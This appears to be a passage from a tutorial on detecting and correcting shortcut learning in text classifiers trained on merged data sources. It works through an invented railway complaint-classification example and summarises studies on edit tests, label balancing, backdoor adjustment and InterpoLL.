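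### A different share of each label

F1 can fall even if a model is just as good at recognising each label. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other messages. These are its results on two sets of 1,000 messages:

| Complaints in the set | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 90% |

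Accuracy stays the same only because the classifier is equally good at both labels. If it caught 95% of complaints but wrongly flagged 20% of non-complaints, its accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 81.5%. The engineer can avoid the problem by comparing accuracy on each label separately, or by matching the class prior before comparing F1. In Verma's audit of news articles, matching the class prior recovered most of the linear classifier's apparent loss on new topics.

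The training data can also change which answer the model gives when it is unsure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an extreme case in logic questions whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". Changing only the seed cut one model's accuracy on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% and did not affect the other two classes. The model had started answering "unknown" instead, which they interpret as a change in its default answer, not in its ability to reason.

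At the railway company, a change like this would show up in emails too, but the model trained on the full mix labelled emails as accurately as before.

### Labels that mean different things

Perhaps the forum's moderators count suggestions as complaints and the company's staff don't. A model trained on both would then flag "A later train on Sundays would be nice" on the feedback page, and the engineer might blame the footer. But the model would also flag suggestions in emails and would classify thank-you notes correctly in any format.

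The simplest check is to strip the formatting from 100 texts from each source, shuffle them, and have one staff member relabel them using the company's definition. If many forum labels change, the engineer can relabel the posts and train again.

There are also formal methods. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a rise in error between two datasets, P and Q, into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relationship between inputs and labels. It compares both datasets on a shared mix of inputs, S:

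total rise = [P's error rates on S − on P's own mix] + [Q's error rates − P's, both on S] + [Q's error rates on Q's own mix − on S]

Suppose 10% of emails and 40% of feedback messages are suggestions. The model gets 20% of ordinary messages wrong in both places, but it gets 30% of suggestions wrong in emails and 60% on the feedback page. Its overall error rises from 21% on emails to 36% on the feedback page. If suggestions make up 25% of the shared mix, the three terms in this 15-point rise are 1.5, 7.5 and 6 points. The first and last come from the larger share of suggestions, and the middle one comes from the higher error rate on suggestions.

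That middle term could mean that the two sets define complaints differently, but it could also come from a shortcut, if the model is flagging suggestions because of the page's format. The answer depends on how finely the engineer describes the texts, which is a particular problem for language. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests applying a related method to extracted concepts or embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), and says analysing raw text directly needs more work. Relabelling 200 texts by hand gives a result that is easier to trust.

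### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model gained in pretraining. If such damage caused the fall in test accuracy, the model should also do worse on tasks unrelated to complaints. Training on the call-centre mix takes as many steps, so it would probably do similar damage.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, are a good model for this kind of reasoning. They turned recordings of Korean conference talks into question-and-answer pairs, using four versions of the process. When they fine-tuned two families of models on the results, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 1.6 points. They worked out what each of three explanations would predict and then checked:

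| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The general-knowledge test falls most | It fell by 0.98 points, and tests in the talks' own fields by 1.93 |
| Overfitting to the training data | The loss depends on the size of the training set | A weak correlation (−0.27), in the wrong direction |
| Unstable training | Seeds differ by more than the loss | The typical spread between seeds was 0.46 points |

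They had also noticed that part of the drop came from the prompt format. The drop was 3.1 points with one fixed format for every model, and 1.6 points with the format that suited each model best.

These checks are quick but not conclusive. Each combination of model and training data had only two seeds, and some forgetting could still have occurred alongside another cause. Ruling out three explanations also didn't identify the right one.

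Shin and Kim were equally careful in their main experiment, in which models looked up answers in the question-and-answer pairs without any training. Accuracy fell from 0.767 to 0.706 when a language model corrected the transcripts first. Failed searches didn't cause the drop, since the models still found material from the right talk 95 to 98% of the time. Changes in wording explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. But correcting the transcripts had also led the system to write almost entirely new questions. Because the transcripts and the questions had changed together, Shin and Kim concluded that they couldn't tell why accuracy fell. The railway's engineer would have the same problem after replacing the forum posts and changing the labelling rules in the same week.

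### A harder test set

A harder test set can explain a gap between dev and test accuracy, but it lowers every model's score, so it is a weak explanation for why the full-mix model gets 63% of the feedback messages right while the email-only model gets 72%.

Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier researchers who collected new test sets for two image benchmarks, using the original methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other, but the models ranked in roughly the same order. The researchers attributed most of the fall to differences in the new images, not to years of tuning on the old ones.

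The models' ranking can change if something about the test set, such as much longer messages, makes it harder for one model than the other. The engineer can check this by comparing the two models on messages of similar length. Two members of staff can also label the feedback messages independently. If they agree on 95% of them, unclear messages can't explain why a model gets 37% wrong.

### Sort the errors by source, label and cue

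If these checks don't rule out a shortcut, the engineer next needs to find which part of the text the model uses. The engineer can start by scoring the model on every combination of source and label, much as Compton and colleagues did with their shortcut and leftover groups, and then read 50 errors and 50 correct answers from the combination with the worst score. Anything that appears mostly in the errors could be the cue.

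Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, turned this into a measurement for question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. They tested seven suspected cues, such as how close the answer is to words from the question. For each cue, they:

1. wrote a short program to measure the cue in every example;
2. split the validation set in two at some value of the cue;
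3. scored the model on 100 random samples of 800 examples from each part;
4. took the distance between the two 95% intervals as the model's reliance on the cue.

If accuracy was between 78% and 84% on one part and between 62% and 70% on the other, the measured reliance would be 8 points, the gap between 70% and 78%. If the intervals overlap, the measured reliance is zero. The dividing value was chosen to make this gap as large as possible, so the engineer should confirm any result on fresh data.

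Examples with a cue may be easier for people as well as models, so the researchers made the same measurement for the people who had annotated the data. Models did worse on questions with long answers, but so did people, and for most models the difference was about the same as for people. Without the human comparison, this would have looked like a shortcut. The researchers also recommend reporting accuracy on the part of the data where the model does worse, because a model can seem to rely less on a cue just by getting worse at the examples where the cue helps.

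Mikula and colleagues found that a model can score better on other datasets while still relying on a cue. One training method was meant to reduce reliance on the distance between question words and the answer. It raised F1 on NaturalQuestions by 7.5 points, but it also increased measured reliance on that distance by 1.1.

### Edit the cue and keep the content

The railway's engineer can't split the feedback page by footer, because every message has one. But the engineer can remove it and see whether the model changes its mind. "Re: umbrella // found it, thanks to the guard at York // Posts: 3, Joined: 2026" becomes "Umbrella: found it, thanks to the guard at York." The right label is the same, so a model with a content rule should give nearly the same answer. For each message, the engineer calculates

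change = P(complaint | edited text) − P(complaint | original text)

and averages the changes separately for complaints and other messages. On real complaints, the content may keep the probability high even without the footer, so the thank-you notes and questions are more informative.

Two comparisons help interpret the result. The first is to run the same edits through the model trained only on emails. In an invented example, removing the forum formatting lowers the probability of a complaint by 41 points for the full-mix model and 2 points for the email model, which suggests that training on the forum posts created the dependence. A model may also react to any unusual text, so the second comparison is to make an edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as changing the name of a station.

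### An automated version

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for cues and the editing. GPT-4o read unlabelled examples from MultiNLI and proposed 625 patterns, each a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the system kept ten that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checked whether a fine-tuned model predicted that label too often on examples that contained the pattern but had a different correct label.

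For the final test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as a cue that the model used if removing it lowered the probability of the matching label by more than 3 points on average, with a significance level of 1%. These are four of the ten:

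| Pattern | Matching label | Average change, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | −7.4 | No | No |

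BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same patterns with all three seeds. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points. Different models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same dataset, so the engineer has to repeat the test after switching models.

The result in the last row is uncertain because only 27 usable edits were available. The average change was about as large as for negation, which passed with 421 edits, so more edits might have changed the verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as a sign that models don't always use a strong cue, since this pattern predicted its label more strongly than any other.

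The edits are imperfect too. A person checked 50 of them and judged that five had changed the right answer, at least slightly. If a tenth of the edits reversed the answer, even a perfect model's probability could fall by up to 10 points on average. Flawed edits can't explain everything, because some of the same edits that changed BERT's output barely changed RoBERTa's, but they are a good reason to read a sample.

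An editing test shows that a model uses a cue, but not that using it is wrong. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the system to online comments labelled toxic or not, the largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are good evidence of toxicity. On film reviews, by contrast, they found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns they could test, most of them lists of words like "terrible" and "superb". They argue that this is because such words are part of what the task measures. It may also be because an editor who removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to replace it with other negative wording.

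Each pattern has to fit in a line of code, which is the main limitation for source shortcuts. A line of code can capture a post count or a greeting, but Ravuru and Srivastava say that it can't capture topic or style. To test house style, the engineer could have a language model rewrite forum-style messages as emails. The rewriting adds a style of its own, so the engineer should also have the model rewrite the same messages in forum style and compare the two versions.

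### Why deleting one cue may change little

Suppose the model adds up several clues to score a thank-you note on the feedback page. The score is in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of a complaint and higher numbers mean a higher chance. The content contributes −1, the post count +2, "Re:" +1.5, the double slashes +1 and the slang +0.5. The total is 4, or a 98% chance of a complaint.

| Version of the message | Log-odds | Chance of a complaint |
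|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 98% |
| Without the post count | 2 | 88% |
| Without "Re:" | 2.5 | 92% |
| Without the double slashes | 3 | 95% |
| Without the slang | 3.5 | 97% |
| Without any of the four | −1 | 27% |
| With the post count only | 1 | 73% |

The model still gives the wrong label when any one cue is deleted, so an engineer who tests the cues one at a time and looks only at the labels might conclude that the model uses none of them. Removing all four shows that it uses at least one, and adding only the post count to the plain message is enough to make the model label a thank-you note as a complaint. The engineer should therefore remove all four cues first and then put them back one at a time.

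In UNMASK's results on online comments, removing interjections alone didn't significantly change BERT's predictions, but interjections did contribute in combination with other cues. By default, UNMASK removes cues together when they occur in the same text, so its figures are upper limits on what each cue does alone.

Retraining after deleting a cue makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to rely more on the remaining cues. Mikula and colleagues used three methods to reduce reliance on one cue at a time, and measured reliance on the others rose by an average of 0.31 to 0.6, depending on the method. Fomin's classifier likewise did no better on unseen datasets without its 14 suspected shortcut features. If the railway company deleted post counts from its training data, the model might learn to recognise the forum from its slang instead.

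## What to do with a source that misleads the model

If the ablations and editing tests both show that the railway company's model treats the forum's style as a sign of a complaint, the engineer can drop the forum posts, change which of them the model trains on, or change how the model learns from them. The simplest remedies also have the best evidence.

### Drop the source, or keep part of it

Dropping the forum posts takes no extra work, because the engineer has already trained a model without them for the ablation. In the invented results, that model scored 72% on the feedback page, compared with 63% for the model trained on the full mix. Dropping the posts makes sense if they teach the model little about complaints that the emails don't, but it is a poor choice if 1,800 emails are too few to learn the task.

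An engineer who keeps only part of the forum should choose that part by its labels. A random sample has about the same share of complaints as the whole forum, so it doesn't remove the shortcut. If one board has about as many thank-you notes as complaints, the company could keep that board and drop the others. But if that board is about lost property, it will teach the model little about late trains.

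### Equalise the label shares

If complaints make up the same share of every source, the source no longer predicts the label. The balanced mix achieves this by discarding forum complaints, which leaves 800 of the 5,600 forum posts. The engineer could instead keep every complaint and use each of the 400 other forum posts 13 times, but the model may memorise the repeated posts.

A third way is to give each text a weight in the loss. Tan and colleagues give the formula for a distribution in which source and label are unrelated, which amounts to this weight:

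weight = P(label) × P(source) / P(label and source together)

In the 8,000 merged texts, it works out as follows:

| Texts | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum complaints | 5,400 | 0.89 | 4,800 |
| Other forum posts | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Email complaints | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Other emails | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 |

Complaints now make up 80% of each source, so knowing the source no longer helps the model predict the label. But the model will still predict far more complaints than the feedback page contains. Aiming for 50% complaints in each source would fix both problems.

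Tan and colleagues compared 18 ways of fine-tuning BERT, with five seeds each. They reversed the link between source and label, then measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of source and label. The scores below are the lowest of those four accuracies, averaged over three collections. In the second column, a trait such as genre or a patient's sex replaces the source.

| Training method | Merged sources | Other traits |
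|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Discard texts until balanced | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Repeat texts until balanced | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA (blends pairs of examples) | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced data) | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The 13 others | 0.56–0.59 | 0.34–0.42 |

Discarding data did best in both columns, and the next-best methods all involve some form of balancing. Choosing a better checkpoint from ordinary training did not work as well, even with the reversed test data to guide the choice. No checkpoint did nearly as well on that data as on familiar data.

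Discarding texts also reduced performance within each source only slightly. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a model ranks positive texts above negative ones, averaged 0.73 within each source, compared with 0.74 for ordinary training and 0.76 for repetition. But these experiments had only two sources and two labels, with both sources and both labels equally common overall. With dozens of sources, the rarest combination of source and label limits how much data is left. Balancing the hospitals' X-rays had more mixed results, and leaving out the second hospital was sometimes still better.

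Balancing is impossible if every post has the same label. Even after balancing, the model can learn to tell boards apart if, for example, the complaints come from one board and the thank-you notes from another.

### Collect counterexamples

The 600 forum posts that aren't complaints are the company's main protection against the shortcut, so the engineer could label more of them. At a minute each, 1,000 posts would take about 17 hours. When all the examples from a source have the same label, adding examples with a different label is the only way to keep the source and still train the model not to predict the label from the source's style.

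The new posts should come from the same boards as the complaints, or they may introduce a new artifact. If there aren't enough such posts, a language model could turn forum complaints into thank-you notes, leaving the footers unchanged. It should also reword some of the complaints without changing their meaning, so that its own style doesn't become a sign of "not a complaint".

### Remove visible artifacts

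Stripping post counts and "Re:" from every text takes little work and keeps all the data. It works only if the company does the same to incoming messages and the engineer can find everything that reveals the source, and the audits of news articles and web pages suggest that people can't find it all. Image researchers have the same difficulty. *Biased data, biased AI*, a study of tissue slides from different hospitals, reports that standardising the colours of the stains doesn't easily remove the hospital's signature.

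Cleaning can also delete evidence. For example, capital letters are part of the forum's style, but people also use them to shout. But the engineer can strip the footers in addition to balancing, then retrain the source classifier to see how well it can still identify the source.

### Adjust for the source

*Backdoor adjustment* keeps all the data and changes the prediction. During training, the model receives the source as an extra input alongside the text. In use, it makes one prediction for each possible source and averages them, weighting each by that source's share of the training data:

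P(label | text) = Σ P(label | text, source) × P(source), summed over the sources

In causal inference, a "back door" is a path that links two variables through a common cause, in this case the source. A quarter of the railway company's merged data comes from the inbox, so the formula becomes:

P(complaint | text) = 0.25 × P(complaint | text, inbox) + 0.75 × P(complaint | text, forum)

Take a thank-you note in the forum's format, with wording four times as likely in an ordinary message as in a complaint. Compare it with an emailed complaint so mild that its wording is only twice as likely in a complaint. These are the chances that each is a complaint:

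| Message | If from the inbox | If from the forum | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note, forum format | 20% | 69% | 69% | 57% |
| Mild complaint, email format | 67% | 95% | 67% | 88% |

The ordinary model recognises each format and ranks the thank-you note above the complaint. The adjusted model puts them in the right order, and its answers would stay the same if the two messages swapped formats. But it still classifies the thank-you note as a complaint, because the average reflects the high share of complaints in the merged data. The company would also have to raise the cut-off or balance the labels.

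Adjustment doesn't work when a source has only one label. If every forum post were a complaint, the model could learn to predict a 100% chance of a complaint whenever the extra input was "forum", and the thank-you note would get 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%.

*Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024) points out that the formula holds only if the variable it adjusts for blocks the back-door paths between the input and the label. If a hard winter changed both what passengers wrote and how often they complained, adjusting for the source alone would not remove the link this created between the text and the label.

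### What the adjustment achieved

Ding and colleagues tested backdoor adjustment on the clinical notes from two hospitals, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They set the source input to 10 instead of 1. Training usually penalises large weights, and a larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the classifier is less likely to use words as a stand-in for the source.

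With simple word features, the adjusted classifier's AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 as the link between hospital and label changed, a narrower range than the ordinary classifier's. Adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 when the positive notes shifted towards the hospital that had supplied few of them in training, and lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 when they shifted the other way. With features from Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, the largest gains were 0.04 to 0.06. The overall share of positive notes was the same in training and testing, so the results don't cover the problem with the cut-off.

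In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) extended the test to Llama 2 and to hate speech. They measured how steeply AUPRC changed as the link between source and label changed, so a slope of zero would mean no sensitivity to that link. In one setting, adjustment cut the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. It helped Llama 2 less, though Llama 2 started with gentler slopes. Still, without adjustment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had only slightly gentler slopes than plain word features did (0.012 against 0.016 in one comparison), so a larger pretrained model gave little protection by itself.

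In both studies, the language models stayed frozen and only the linear classifier learned the task. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of BERT in 2026, the adjustment became unreliable. These are the worst accuracies among the four combinations after they reversed the link:

| Collection | Ordinary | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Toxic comments | 0.51 | 0.38 |
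| Natural language inference | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the settings were tuned for ordinary training but not for the adjustment. That probably doesn't explain a 31-point drop on the same collection of notes where the linear version had helped. More likely, a fully fine-tuned network can change its features and keep inferring the source from the text, regardless of the extra input. The adjustment is therefore worth trying on a frozen model but is a poor first choice for full fine-tuning.

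### Train with a method that resists shortcuts

The most promising recent method for text is interpolated learning, or InterpoLL. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, start by training a very small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts. They call the examples it gets right the majority and those it gets wrong the minority. As the main model trains, they blend its internal representation of each majority example with that of a random minority example that has the same label:

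blend = (1 − λ) × majority example + λ × minority example, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5

Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for forum style and −1 for email style. If λ is 0.3, blending a forum complaint with an emailed one gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The blend is still labelled "complaint", but forum style is now a weaker clue to that label.

They compared the method with ordinary training on three tasks, using BERT and five seeds. The shifted tests contain examples where the usual shortcuts fail:

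| Task | Dev, ordinary | Dev, InterpoLL | Shifted test, ordinary | Shifted test, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 84.9% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| Fact-checking | 88.4% | 87.8% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Matching questions | 90.2% | 89.8% | 33.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL averaged 67.1% on the shifted tests, compared with 63.2% for the best of nine other methods. With T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over five such tests from 70.8% to 77.3%. Training took five hours instead of four, but the engineer doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance.

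With 5% of the training labels made wrong, accuracy on the inference dev set fell from 84.9% to 41.8% under ordinary training, while InterpoLL's fell only to 64.8%. The first drop looks oddly large, because fine-tuned models usually lose much less accuracy from so few errors. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that InterpoLL handles bad labels. In principle, bad labels should hurt InterpoLL, because the small model will get many mislabelled texts wrong and the method will then treat them as useful counterexamples.

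More importantly, Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL on shortcuts such as word overlap, not on merged sources, and didn't compare it with simply balancing the data. LISA, which also blends examples, did worse than plain balancing on merged sources when Tan and colleagues compared them. They cite a suggestion that LISA's gains come from implicitly balancing the data. Fomin's seven attempts to fix the malicious-prompt classifier didn't close the performance gap.

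A method's success can also depend on how the engineer defines the groups. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, was the strongest rival to InterpoLL on the shifted tests but did no better than ordinary training on merged sources. One likely reason is that the merged-source comparison treated each source as a single group. A model that calls every forum post a complaint still has a low average loss on the forum. The groups should be combinations of source and label, so that the forum's thank-you notes count separately.

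### Too few examples to choose a remedy

Most of these methods have settings that must be tuned on a dev set with enough counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows what happens when there are too few. It tested five correction methods on nine versions of image datasets. Eight of the versions had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each minority group made up 1% of the data, or eight training images and two validation images.

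The average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue, averaged again over the nine versions, was as follows:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC (removes the cue from the network's internal activity) | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC (penalises sensitivity to the cue) | 78.9% |
| CFKD (generates new counterexamples) | 84.1% |

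CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer, then a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods didn't have this help, so CFKD's lead is partly evidence for collecting counterexamples.

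DFR did badly partly because the network had already memorised the images used to retrain its last layer. The loss on them was close to zero, so there was little left to learn. An engineer who tries DFR should hold back some balanced texts from the first round of training.

Validation scores were too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of model. On one set of tissue images, the uncorrected network averaged 75.0% in validation and 55.3% on the test set over the four combinations. On one set of portraits, P-ClArC had the best validation result when applied at the first layer, but the sixth layer gave the best test result. On images of ovarian follicles, where the dev groups were larger, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, and changing one setting would have raised this to 81.1%.

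Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting two validation examples both right. If an engineer tries 20 settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck is over 99%. These networks were trained from scratch on small images, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to text, but the arithmetic still applies. The railway company's dev set has 200 non-complaint forum posts, which keeps the standard error of accuracy on that group to about 3.5 points. The company also knows where every text came from, whereas Delzer and Bender had to estimate the groups in some experiments, with accuracy as low as 20% for one minority group.

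### When a flawed source is worth keeping

Forum posts may teach the model about problems that rarely appear in the inbox, such as broken heating or missed connections. Dropping the posts removes that information along with the shortcut. Whether dropping them is worthwhile depends on which messages the company receives.

In the invented ablation results, the full-mix model scores 79% on emails and 63% on the feedback page, while the emails-only model scores 78% and 72%. If nine in ten future messages are emails, both models average 77.4%. The flawed source raises overall accuracy if the share of emails is larger than that and lowers it if the share is smaller. But overall accuracy counts all errors equally. The full-mix model wrongly flags 68% of feedback messages that aren't complaints, and the company may care more about those errors than about one extra point on emails.

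The company doesn't have to choose between these two models, though. The best reason for keeping a flawed source usually supports keeping a repaired version instead. Here, the balanced mix scores 79% on emails and 76% on the feedback page, so on these figures it keeps the benefit of the posts and removes most of the harm.

### A decision rule

The engineer should choose the rule before looking at the scores. In the table below, "better" and "worse" mean a difference in scores on the feedback page that is too large to attribute to seeds or to the choice of messages.

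| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The full mix is no worse than emails only, overall and on each label | Keep all the posts |
| The full mix is worse, but the balanced mix is better than emails only | Keep the balanced posts and collect more counterexamples |
| The full mix is worse, and the balanced mix about equals emails only | Drop the posts |
| Both mixes are worse than emails only | Drop the posts and check their labels |
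| The call-centre mix is as bad as the full mix | Look for a fault in the training or in outside data generally |

Before concluding that balancing the labels helped, the engineer should rule out the effect of size by comparing the balanced mix with the full mix reduced to the same size. If the source has only one label, it can't be balanced, so the engineer can either drop it or collect counterexamples first. The engineer should try more complex training methods last, and adopt one only if it beats the balanced mix.

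The invented results seem to fit the second row, but with only 200 messages, the balanced mix's four-point lead over emails only could be luck. If the two models disagree on 20% of messages, it takes about 500 messages to tell a four-point difference from chance. The company could label 300 more, or treat the result as a tie and drop the posts. It could also use the call-centre notes instead, which scored 77% without any repair.

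### Confirm the fix on new data

The engineer then runs the old full-mix model and the chosen model once on the second sample of feedback messages, which wasn't used in the diagnosis. Suppose accuracy rises from 63% to 76% on 200 messages and the two models disagree on 30% of them. The uncertainty in the 13-point gain is then about seven points either way, so the improvement is real. Most of it should come from messages that aren't complaints. If accuracy on those messages hasn't changed, the shortcut is probably still there and something else has improved.

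Removing the footers from these messages should now barely change the model's answers. A stress test can check the model further by varying the link between source and label. When Tan and colleagues did this, the worst group's accuracy followed nearly a straight line against the strength of the link on a logarithmic scale, and that line explained 86 to 97% of the variation on the three merged collections. The railway's engineer can label some new emails and forum posts and build three test sets in which complaints make up 90%, 50% and 10% of the forum posts, adjusting the emails to keep the overall share of complaints the same. If the worst group's accuracy is about the same on all three, the model no longer depends on how often forum users complain.
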